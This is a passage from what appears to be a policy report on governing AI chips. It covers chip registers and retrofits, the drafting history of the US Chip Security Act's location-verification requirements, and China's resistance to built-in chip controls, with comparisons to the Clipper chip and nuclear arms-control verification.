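These chips are easy to list, because until recently they stayed with the company that designed them, but they are harder to govern than the GPUs Nvidia sells to cloud companies. Nvidia signs the firmware for those GPUs, while the firm that might want to evade the rule is the customer. Google has both roles with the TPU, since it designs the chip, controls its firmware, owns it and trains models on it. Google could remove a licence check with its own signing key, so a regulator would need control of that key or an independent device to enforce the check. Listing the chips may also get harder, since Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such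 as Anthropic.

The supply chain is less fragmented than chip design. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast stacked memory, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A treaty body could count chips at the packaging plant, regardless of who designed them. Counting memory stacks would be a useful cross-check, but it would miss designs like Groq's first chip, which has no stacked memory.

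Chinese chips are a more serious gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to roughly 530,000 H100s, but warns against taking its ranges for Huawei too literally. The count also leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as their main supplier.

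A scheme that covered every chip except Huawei's would miss only about 3 per cent of new computing power. But if the chips Huawei ships in one quarter performed as rated, together they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days. An American rule cannot require Huawei to fit the function, so covering its chips depends on an agreement with China.

How many chips would carry the function also depends on how long China needs foreign technology. Ansari cites one assessment that places Chinese manufacturing generations behind in areas such as lithography, and another that finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari worries that developing the stronger mechanisms would take about as long as production stays in the hands of so few firms, so governments could finish the design just as they lose the power to make everyone use it.

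### What to do with old chips

Retrofitting is the most direct option. A firmware update could add a licence check to an H100, and an owner could install a guarantee processor on a new network card or seal a whole rack. Petrie's scattered security blocks, however, cannot be added to a finished chip. Older models have fewer features that a retrofit could use. For example, the roughly 900,000 A100s that Nvidia shipped in 2022 and 2023 lack confidential computing. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners would return some fraction of the old chips for retrofitting, but smugglers would not return theirs.

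Registration is cheaper. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' sales records and any government registries. They expect high coverage because a small number of large companies own most of the chips and already keep records for export control. Five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Aarne and Petrie would set a low registration threshold so that governments could later extend oversight to smaller chips without searching for them. However, a register does not restrict what a chip does between inspections, and a government could press its companies to falsify entries.

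Moving chips into monitored sites gives much stronger control, and it works even for chips with no security features. Inspectors could watch the building, use meters outside the chips and, as a last resort, have the power cut from a single point. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes this step. The largest owners already keep their chips in big data centres, so the burden of moving would fall mainly on universities and smaller firms. The draft spares the smallest of them by exempting clusters of up to 16 H100s, which would need about five years at 40 per cent utilisation to reach 10^24 FLOP.

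Retiring the chips is the most certain option, but also the most expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by late October 2025, at around $25,000 each. Buying them all back at that price would cost about $108 billion, and owners have little reason to accept less because they can rent the chips out at high prices. The draft treaty has a cheaper option for chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, which is to switch them off and keep checking that they stay off.

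A government could combine these measures, but it would need the register first, since it can't recall, move or buy back chips it doesn't know about. The register would probably leave out gaming GPUs. Some are nearly as powerful as data-centre chips, but Aarne and Petrie would exempt them, because anyone buying enough for a large cluster would be conspicuous and the burden of tracking every gamer's computer would outweigh the benefit. They think training a very powerful model across a large number of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten are less sure, and list low-communication training on consumer GPUs among the trends that could make a limit harder to enforce.

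## The American attempt to require location verification by law

A government can spread a built-in function by making it a condition of export. The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. On 3 December 2026 the Act cleared the last obstacle to inclusion in Congress's annual defence bill. But drafts since July 2025 have counted on-site audits as a mechanism, so the Act could become law without adding anything to the chips.

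### From May 2025 to December 2026

In spring 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. The bill that he and seven other House members introduced on 15 May required only tracking, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its lead sponsor was Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version.

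In August 2025 Huizenga drafted an amendment to add the Act to that year's defence bill, but it did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By July, senators had put it in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. *Tech* (2026), a news item on Sen. Banks's website, reported that the package also included two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of the equipment for making them.

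A scandal involving Nvidia then added to support for chip restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. US intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that the executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. The Republican speaker of the House and the House Democratic leader both supported putting chip restrictions in the final defence bill.

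Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott had not previously signalled support for the bills.

When Eastland reported the agreement, the negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the package, and the president would have to sign it. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed very little, so the earlier drafts are a reasonable guide to what the law would require, although they differ considerably from one another.

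### How the drafts changed

The table compares the bill as introduced with three later versions.

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, after a report to Congress |
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Permit location verification | Show reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
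| Are on-site audits listed? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to report diversion | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Assessment of further functions | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years | Within two years |
| Must Commerce impose the functions it selects? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025) required chips to be "outfitted with" mechanisms for location verification. In its most important change, a July 2025 redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), replaced this phrase with "secured by". The new wording could be met by measures outside the chip, such as a locked room or an auditor's inspection.

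All the drafts identify the chips they cover mainly by export classification numbers, which depend on performance. The 2025 redrafts let Commerce narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres. The latest version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), excludes CPUs, network switches and everything not designed or marketed for data centres. It would therefore not cover gaming GPUs, even powerful ones.

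The June amendment also excludes chips inside the United States. It would cover chips already abroad only if somebody re-exported them or transferred them within the country they are in. A GPU that reached Singapore in 2025 and stayed with its buyer would not need a location verification mechanism, so the law would start with the same stock of chips lacking one as any other scheme.

Successive versions of the text broadened the duty to report diversion, then let Commerce decide whether to impose it. The August 2025 draft would have required a licence holder to notify Commerce on obtaining credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The committee's version required a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs and a 1 per cent failure rate could have 1,000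 such cases after each round of checks, although the text allows reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism before reporting. The June amendment keeps this trigger but provides only that the final rule "may include" the duty, so Commerce could require chips to have a mechanism without requiring anyone to report what it found.

The bill also dropped most other built-in functions. The May 2025 text required Commerce to study workload verification, meaning checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functionality of smuggled chips. The second topic was all that remained of Foster's start-up lock. By August 2025, the bill included neither. Commerce would still have to study protection against tampering, and could study any other method of preventing unauthorised use.

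Even useful results might take years to reach a chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could spend two years on its assessment and another two before requiring the improvements. If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, buyers might not get chips with those improvements until the end of 2030. By then, Nvidia would probably have replaced the current generation of chips more than once.

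### Audits instead of chips

The acceptable mechanisms in the June amendment include a ping-based location check through a landmark server, using software or firmware; a periodic on-site audit or inventory; and a periodic "attestation". Attestation here means a company's assurance that all its chips are accounted for, not a message signed by the chip. The company would have to be based in the United States, a subsidiary of such a company, or one that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce may accept other methods if they give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

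Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports the bill, said ahead of Huang's appearance before the Banking Committee that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". None of the drafts since July 2025 guarantees that. Eastland describes the final version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it still allows a choice between the two.

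The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports on-site audits partly because some data centres have no internet connection. An auditor can also count chips in storage, which a test based on message delays cannot find.

But smugglers have apparently prepared for auditors. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. Checking serial numbers against a list could miss the dummies, but sending each GPU a random number and asking for a signed reply would soon expose them, because they have no keys to sign with. The drafts allow an audit to replace this signing function, but an audit that used it would be much stronger.

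Rehman, who has no legal training and presents the criticism as a quick reading, makes a related point about the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditor is coming can borrow chips for the day and hide any that should not be there. Nuclear inspectors therefore make some visits at random or at short notice. The June text would let Commerce do the same but does not require it.

Commerce could also apply different mechanisms to different regions and companies. It might accept written assurances from Microsoft or Google for their foreign data centres and require delay-based checks from a new cloud company in Malaysia. That would concentrate the effort where smuggling seems most likely, but most exported chips might never have their location checked, because a handful of American companies own so many of them.

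The flexibility makes the bill cheap for the government. In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects that Commerce would need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. Ten people could write rules and process licences but could not audit data centres around the world, so companies would have to pay for most of the checking.

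CBO expects private companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a significant burden. This estimate covers only the cost of giving Commerce information that firms already have. It excludes the cost of the mechanisms themselves because nobody is entitled to an export licence, so new conditions on one do not count as a mandate.

### Assessment first

Under the June amendment, Commerce would spend much of the first year deciding what to require. On the day the Act became law, the department would begin an assessment of possible mechanisms, their costs and the incentives that might persuade the industry to adopt them. It would have to consult chip companies, security experts and academics. For an Act signed on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

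| Step | Days after signing | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement in force | 365 | 31 December 2027 |

The schedule leaves only 95 days between the proposed and final rules, but the industry says the technology needs years of review.

The report is important because its recommendations would limit what the law requires. The committee's version would have required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June amendment requires it only to the extent consistent with those recommendations. For example, the law would require only audits if Commerce recommended nothing else.

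However, another clause limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the Act becomes law. This protects companies from having to invent something within a year, but Nvidia would have trouble arguing that nothing feasible existed in December 2026, because its Fleet Intelligence is already in use.

### The case for a mandate

The sponsors mainly argue that companies and officials have not stopped smuggling with existing measures. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises the prosecutions that the House's select committee on China cites. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending AI chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips there. Bloomberg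 Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a week before the committee vote, gave the bill new urgency.

The reported details of such cases can be unreliable. The Washington Examiner describes an alleged plot to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, or about $283,000 each. That is roughly ten times the price of an H100 and much closer to the price of a server containing eight of them, so the real number of chips may have been nearer 5,000. These cases are also allegations, and investigators found the suspects without any tracking in the chips. However, location checks are well suited to detecting a shipment that goes legally to Malaysia and then disappears, because Malaysia is far enough from most of China for response times to help tell the two locations apart.

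The sponsors also make a strategic argument. The select committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed its AI model with Nvidia chips restricted from export to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States should not export advanced chips unless it is confident that the Chinese military will not get them.

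The bill has support outside Congress from groups that do not always agree about AI. In its *Action Alert* (2026), the hawkish foreign policy group FDD Action urged the committee to approve the bill. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter asking Congress to keep all three chip bills in the final defence package. The Center for AI Safety is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, but its Action Fund argues for the bill largely on national security grounds.

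The CAIS Action Fund also answers the claim that the technology is unproven. Trade associations had argued that engineers should validate it "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect, but nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. The Fund adds that chips already send their owners temperature and power readings, so a location check would need only a small software addition. This argument is convincing for chips that are online and whose owners cooperate. It has little bearing on an owner who has leased a private cable to beat the timing test, though a longer pilot might help measure that problem.

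### Nvidia and the chip industry

Nvidia set out its objections in an August 2025 blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a secret way into a chip is a vulnerability no matter who it was meant for, because hackers and hostile governments will look for it too. He compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a key for the authorities. The government dropped it after researchers found flaws. Reber distinguished backdoors and kill switches from phone-tracking software, which the phone's owner controls.

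The post is persuasive about remote shutdown, but location verification does not need a backdoor, and the software that passes on the chip's signed replies can be open for anyone to inspect. Reber's distinction about control is the stronger point, because under the Act the owner would run the check to meet a foreign government's requirement and could not turn it off without consequences.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly warns that security flaws in the new feature could spread to every system that relies on American chips. Any added software can contain mistakes, and identical software on millions of valuable machines would attract attackers. The harm from a flaw depends on what the software can do. A flaw might expose a customer's location if the software only times signed replies, but it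 might shut down a data centre if the software can stop the chip.

In response, the drafts list things the Act does not direct Commerce to do. These include requiring a kill switch, or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The June amendment also does not direct the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June amendment is weaker. It specifies only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch. It does not forbid one, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. A worried customer could reasonably want an outright ban. The same list once excluded anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity,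 and now excludes only what would "meaningfully undermine" it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's public doubts about feasibility have become much less convincing since Nvidia, one of its members, made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia did this three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the tool is free, so cost is not much of an objection either.

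Nvidia's programme cannot replace a law, because the company chooses which customers it applies to, can change the terms at any time, and loses a sale if it cuts off a customer who refuses. A law would also bind AMD and any other American designer that exports similar chips. Nvidia's decision does make the mandate less of a burden for the company, because its competitors would have to do what it has already started doing.

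### The administration's position

The sponsors present the bill as White House policy, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan only recommended exploring location verification, which is well short of supporting a law that requires it. The plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore using location verification features on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the select committee on China, said the bill would advance the plan by implementing location verification, according to a release from Rep. Huizenga's office.

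The administration's later record is mixed. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to keep another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence package. That December it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. By July 2026 it had taken no public position on the three bills. In November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the White House added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act and officials gave technical advice on the Match Act, but it did not endorse the package. Eastland notes that the administration usually lobbies for final changes while the House and Senate reconcile their versions of the defence bill, and the Chip Security Act survived that stage.

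The H200 decision also shows that a location law would not stop all Chinese access to these chips. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. A chip that reaches Beijing under a valid licence has not been illegally diverted, so it would pass the Act's check. The Act also would not stop a Chinese company from renting a GPU that stays in Malaysia. Commerce issued a separate rule on such rentals in November, and the AI Overwatch Act has provisions on them too.

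### Requirement or reward

Congress could have encouraged location verification instead of requiring it, by making exports easier for chips that carry it. In 2023, the Commerce Department asked whether to take a similar approach and exempt chips with effective limits on training from export controls. The Chip Security Act combines a requirement with incentives. Huizenga's (2025) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, the version proposed for the previous defence bill, would have allowed chips with improved mechanisms to qualify for faster licensing. The June 2026 amendment directs Commerce to develop incentives and to recommend changes to the export rules, including which countries could receive chips with a mechanism.

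Faster licensing could be worth a lot to a buyer. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia is waiting for 10,000 GPUs that it could rent out for $2 an hour each. Getting the licence 90 days sooner would bring in up to:

10,000 × $2 × 24 × 90 = $43.2 million

That is more than three times the highest estimate of the yearly cost of running landmark servers worldwide, $12.5 million. An honest company would probably accept a location check in return, and might even ask for one. But the reward works only where licences are slow or hard to get, because a buyer in a country that already receives chips freely would gain nothing by accepting the function.

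A purely voluntary scheme would also miss the buyers it was meant to catch, because a front company that planned to send its chips to China would decline the function and wait for an ordinary licence. Commerce could refuse ordinary licences to buyers it did not know well, but that would make the function effectively compulsory for them.

If Commerce adds a location check to the existing export controls and smugglers learn to defeat it, the controls are about as effective as they were before. But if Commerce has relaxed the controls because it trusts the check, smugglers can get more chips than they could before. Relaxing the controls therefore requires a stronger mechanism than adding a check to them does, and certainly a stronger one than a periodic audit announced in advance.

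A mandate, unlike a reward, may drive foreign buyers who dislike the requirement to suppliers who are not subject to it. The June amendment lets Commerce waive the rules if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A waiver would be hard to justify today, because Huawei provides only about 3 per cent of new AI computing power. It would be easier to justify if Chinese factories caught up, and Commerce might then have to drop the requirement in the countries where smuggling was most likely.

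## Why states resist built-in controls

Eleven weeks after US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether outsiders could track its chips or switch them off. No law yet required any chip to report its location, but Beijing said it feared remote control and spying. Governments may also worry that monitoring would expose their secrets, or that a rival could refuse them permission to use machines they had paid for. Those that export chips may worry that buyers would go elsewhere.

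### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign manufacturers could control chips and devices through back doors, for example to turn on microphones or collect data. It recommended Chinese chips for sensitive posts. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

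According to the English text in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia. American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents but did not mention any test of an H20.

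A formal security review was a bigger threat to Nvidia than a summons, which is not a penalty, or a fine. The largest fine that Geopolitechs mentions is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), too little to matter much to Nvidia. The CAC opened a security review of the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese firms became wary of buying them.

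The day after Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked the company for "convincing proof of security" (Jiang, 2025). The same commentary said cybersecurity was as important as defending national territory, according to the China Media Project. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, then alleged that a hardware back door could shut the chips down, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

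Nvidia couldn't easily provide such proof, because it could demonstrate that a chip had some feature, but not that tens of billions of transistors contained no hidden one. Remote control also wouldn't need a secret circuit. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, so the US government could order it to put a shutdown function in an official update, and any owner who installed the update would get the function.

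Representative Foster's idea of a start-up lock gave Beijing some reason for suspicion. The bill never required one, but a buyer who expects to keep a chip for five years also has to consider what a later Congress might require.

### From warnings to import controls

Over the following months, China moved from warnings to restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported notices discouraging companies from using the H20, above all for government or national security work. CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?* describes an August 2025 rule requiring publicly owned data-centre companies to get at least half their chips from Chinese producers. In September, the CAC told technology companies to stop testing and cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China,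 according to Tom's Hardware. By November, data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Goreja's *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions* adds that centres less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed.

The same thing happened with the more powerful H200 after President Trump agreed to allow its sale. In January 2026 Beijing told customs officers to keep it out, according to heise online's *USA allow export, but China does not let second-rate AI chips in*. By May the US had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms* reported that none had received any chips. ByteDance and Tencent got the first deliveries in August, under import licences Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*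 (James, 2026) reports that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by mid-November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. It also reports, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so by Epoch AI's estimates the waiting chips had more computing power than everything Huawei shipped in 2025. The 600,000 figure may be too high, because at $25,000 each the chips would be worth $15 billion, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of such chips to China for the quarter that ended in October. But Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold.

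Beijing must have had strong reasons to keep out that much computing power during a shortage. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to keep investing in domestic chips. One Chinese commentary complained that the H20 was dated and bad for the environment as well as unsafe, according to The Daily Star's *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*. Beijing had also concluded by September 2025 that Chinese processors at least matched the reduced versions of its chips that Nvidia could sell, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025).

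A later decision helps separate the two motives. In September 2026 China's industry ministry told some companies that it intended to let them buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, according to NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says*. The Standard's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies then ordered more than three million of them. If officials really thought Nvidia could switch off its chips at will, it would be reckless to let companies that run many of the country's online services depend on millions of them.

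Beijing probably did still fear sabotage where it would do the most harm. According to The Decoder (2026), Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Beijing would let companies use the H200 commercially but, on security grounds, would still bar the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned firms from using it. The rules for commercial buyers changed with the supply of chips, and industrial policy explains them better than fear of sabotage does. Dropping location verification would therefore have removed one of Beijing's arguments without opening the Chinese market.

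### The Clipper chip

CPO Magazine points out that Nvidia aimed its comparison with the Clipper chip mainly at American lawmakers. The National Security Agency developed the chip to encrypt telephone calls, and the Clinton administration introduced it in 1993.

Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip used this key to encrypt the call's temporary key, then sent the result in a short block of data along with the conversation. Investigators with legal authority could get both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the block and listen. Private buyers never had to use the chip. The government made it a standard for its own telephones, hoped that these purchases would lead everyone else to adopt it, and made devices containing it easier to export than other strong encryption.

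In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the US government's Clipper chip to encrypt calls while escaping the surveillance built into it. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators could use to decrypt the conversation. The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. The call would then go through with a block that was useless to investigators. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy telephones whose keys were held by the US government, and anyone with a computer could get strong encryption software free. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

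Unlike Clipper, a location check doesn't need access to anyone's data. It is also harder to avoid by choosing another product, because buyers can't replace a GPU with downloaded software. But Clipper shows that dividing a key reassures people only if they trust at least one of the holders. Two agencies of the US government held the halves of each Clipper key, which protected Americans if one agency was dishonest but did nothing for foreign buyers. Those buyers would see much the same problem in an operating licence that needed signatures from both the Commerce Department and the Pentagon.

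### Secrets that monitoring would expose

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general explanation for states' reluctance in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state will sign an agreement only if monitoring can show that its rival is complying. But the same monitoring also reveals information about the state itself that a rival might use in an attack. If proving compliance requires revealing more than a state safely can, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race. Their cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the Cold War, and the great powers between the world wars.

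Iraq shows that a state's fear of being spied on through monitoring can be reasonable. In January 1999, a month after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Suppose a defence ministry has to prove that it kept a training run below 10^24 FLOP. The number reveals little, but to check it in the traditional way, inspectors would need the data centre's address, which is useful for planning an air strike, and the number of chips, which indicates the size of the programme. If they looked at the training data, they might learn what the model was for. A company would similarly worry about a competitor finding out how much computing its next product had used and when it might be ready.

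A signed certificate from the chip could reduce how much a state has to reveal, but both sides would first want to examine the chip's design closely. This would expose less of the owner's work but more of the manufacturer's, and a government might object on behalf of its chip industry. Inspectors would also still need to visit the building to check the seals, so the state could not hide it.

### Dependence on a rival's permission

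Even if China were certain that a chip had no back door, it might not want to rely on a foreign licence. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the Trump administration aimed to keep China dependent on American technology by selling it the H20, and notes that this conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. China's current five-year plan emphasises homegrown innovation, according to *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026). By May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued two sets of rules on supply-chain security, and officials were looking for foreign dependencies throughout the country's critical technology.

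Chinese companies' access to computing power depends partly on American decisions, and in November 2026 the US restricted it again. From the 19th, it required a licence for foreign data centres that rent computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese customers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that such rentals supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 per cent. Soon afterwards the developer Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million deal for data-centre capacity in Indonesia. Zhipu AI had planned to release its next model that month, but the rules could delay it until 2027.

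These companies lost access to chips in other countries. With an operating licence, Washington could also cut off access to chips inside China, so Beijing has good reason to prefer a slower Chinese processor that doesn't need a licence.

### Customers and suppliers

Exporting states have the opposite worry, that customers will respond to controls by learning to do without the exporters' chips. The US government has made this argument. When it eased the rules on the H200 in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

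Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and Jensen Huang says its share has fallen to effectively zero. Huang wants the controls relaxed, but independent observers also say Nvidia's share has fallen. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole domestic market. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge says developers there still prefer Nvidia's chips. Chinese manufacturers cannot meet demand, though Triolo thinks that could start to change in 2027.

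Nearly all of this evidence concerns bans and import limits, so it is a poor guide to how a built-in function would affect sales. Three million orders for the RTX Pro 5500 suggest that many buyers will buy from a distrusted supplier if they need chips badly enough. A more direct test began when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Their reaction will be informative only if they can buy good AI chips elsewhere, and such chips are scarce for now.

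### Governments without a position

Only the United States and China appear to have official positions on governance functions built into AI chips. The public statements and agreements of the European Union, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia concern access to chips, so they are only indirect evidence of what these governments would accept.

In January 2025, the European Commission objected to the Biden administration's proposed limits on chip exports, which treated some EU members worse than others. It argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration withdrew the limits before they took effect. In February 2025, India and the United States agreed to draw up a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. Neither episode shows whether the EU or India would object to a location check, though both might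 dislike a licence that the United States could revoke.

The Gulf states have accepted more conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Neither country had a comparable alternative supplier, so the deal is better evidence of American bargaining power than of enthusiasm for the conditions.

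Malaysia has used ordinary law, requiring permits since July 2025 for the export or transit of American AI chips. Since November 2026 the US has required licences for exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An honest data centre operator in any of these countries could benefit from being able to prove that its chips were still there. Their governments may therefore have more use for location verification than Europe does, but they have not publicly asked for it.

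### How nuclear inspectors gained access

States have accepted intrusive checks before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how verification worked under three kinds of nuclear agreement and why governments agreed to it. Nearly all states now declare the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to international inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons, information at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre.

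Each of the strongest verification systems that Baker studied had a weaker predecessor. The first US–Soviet limits on missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other intelligence that each side collected for itself. The two governments later added declarations and inspections, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones, where more was at stake. Inspections to stop the spread of nuclear weapons began with research reactors and gradually extended to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

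Some of this progress came from a failure in Iraq, where inspectors concentrated on the sites that the government had declared and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon using others. Governments responded with agreements that gave inspectors much more power to investigate undeclared sites. A chip treaty that only monitored registered data centres would have the same weakness, and governments might not correct it until somebody had trained a forbidden model elsewhere. Iraq had not finished its bomb, but a finished model might already have been copied by the time governments acted.

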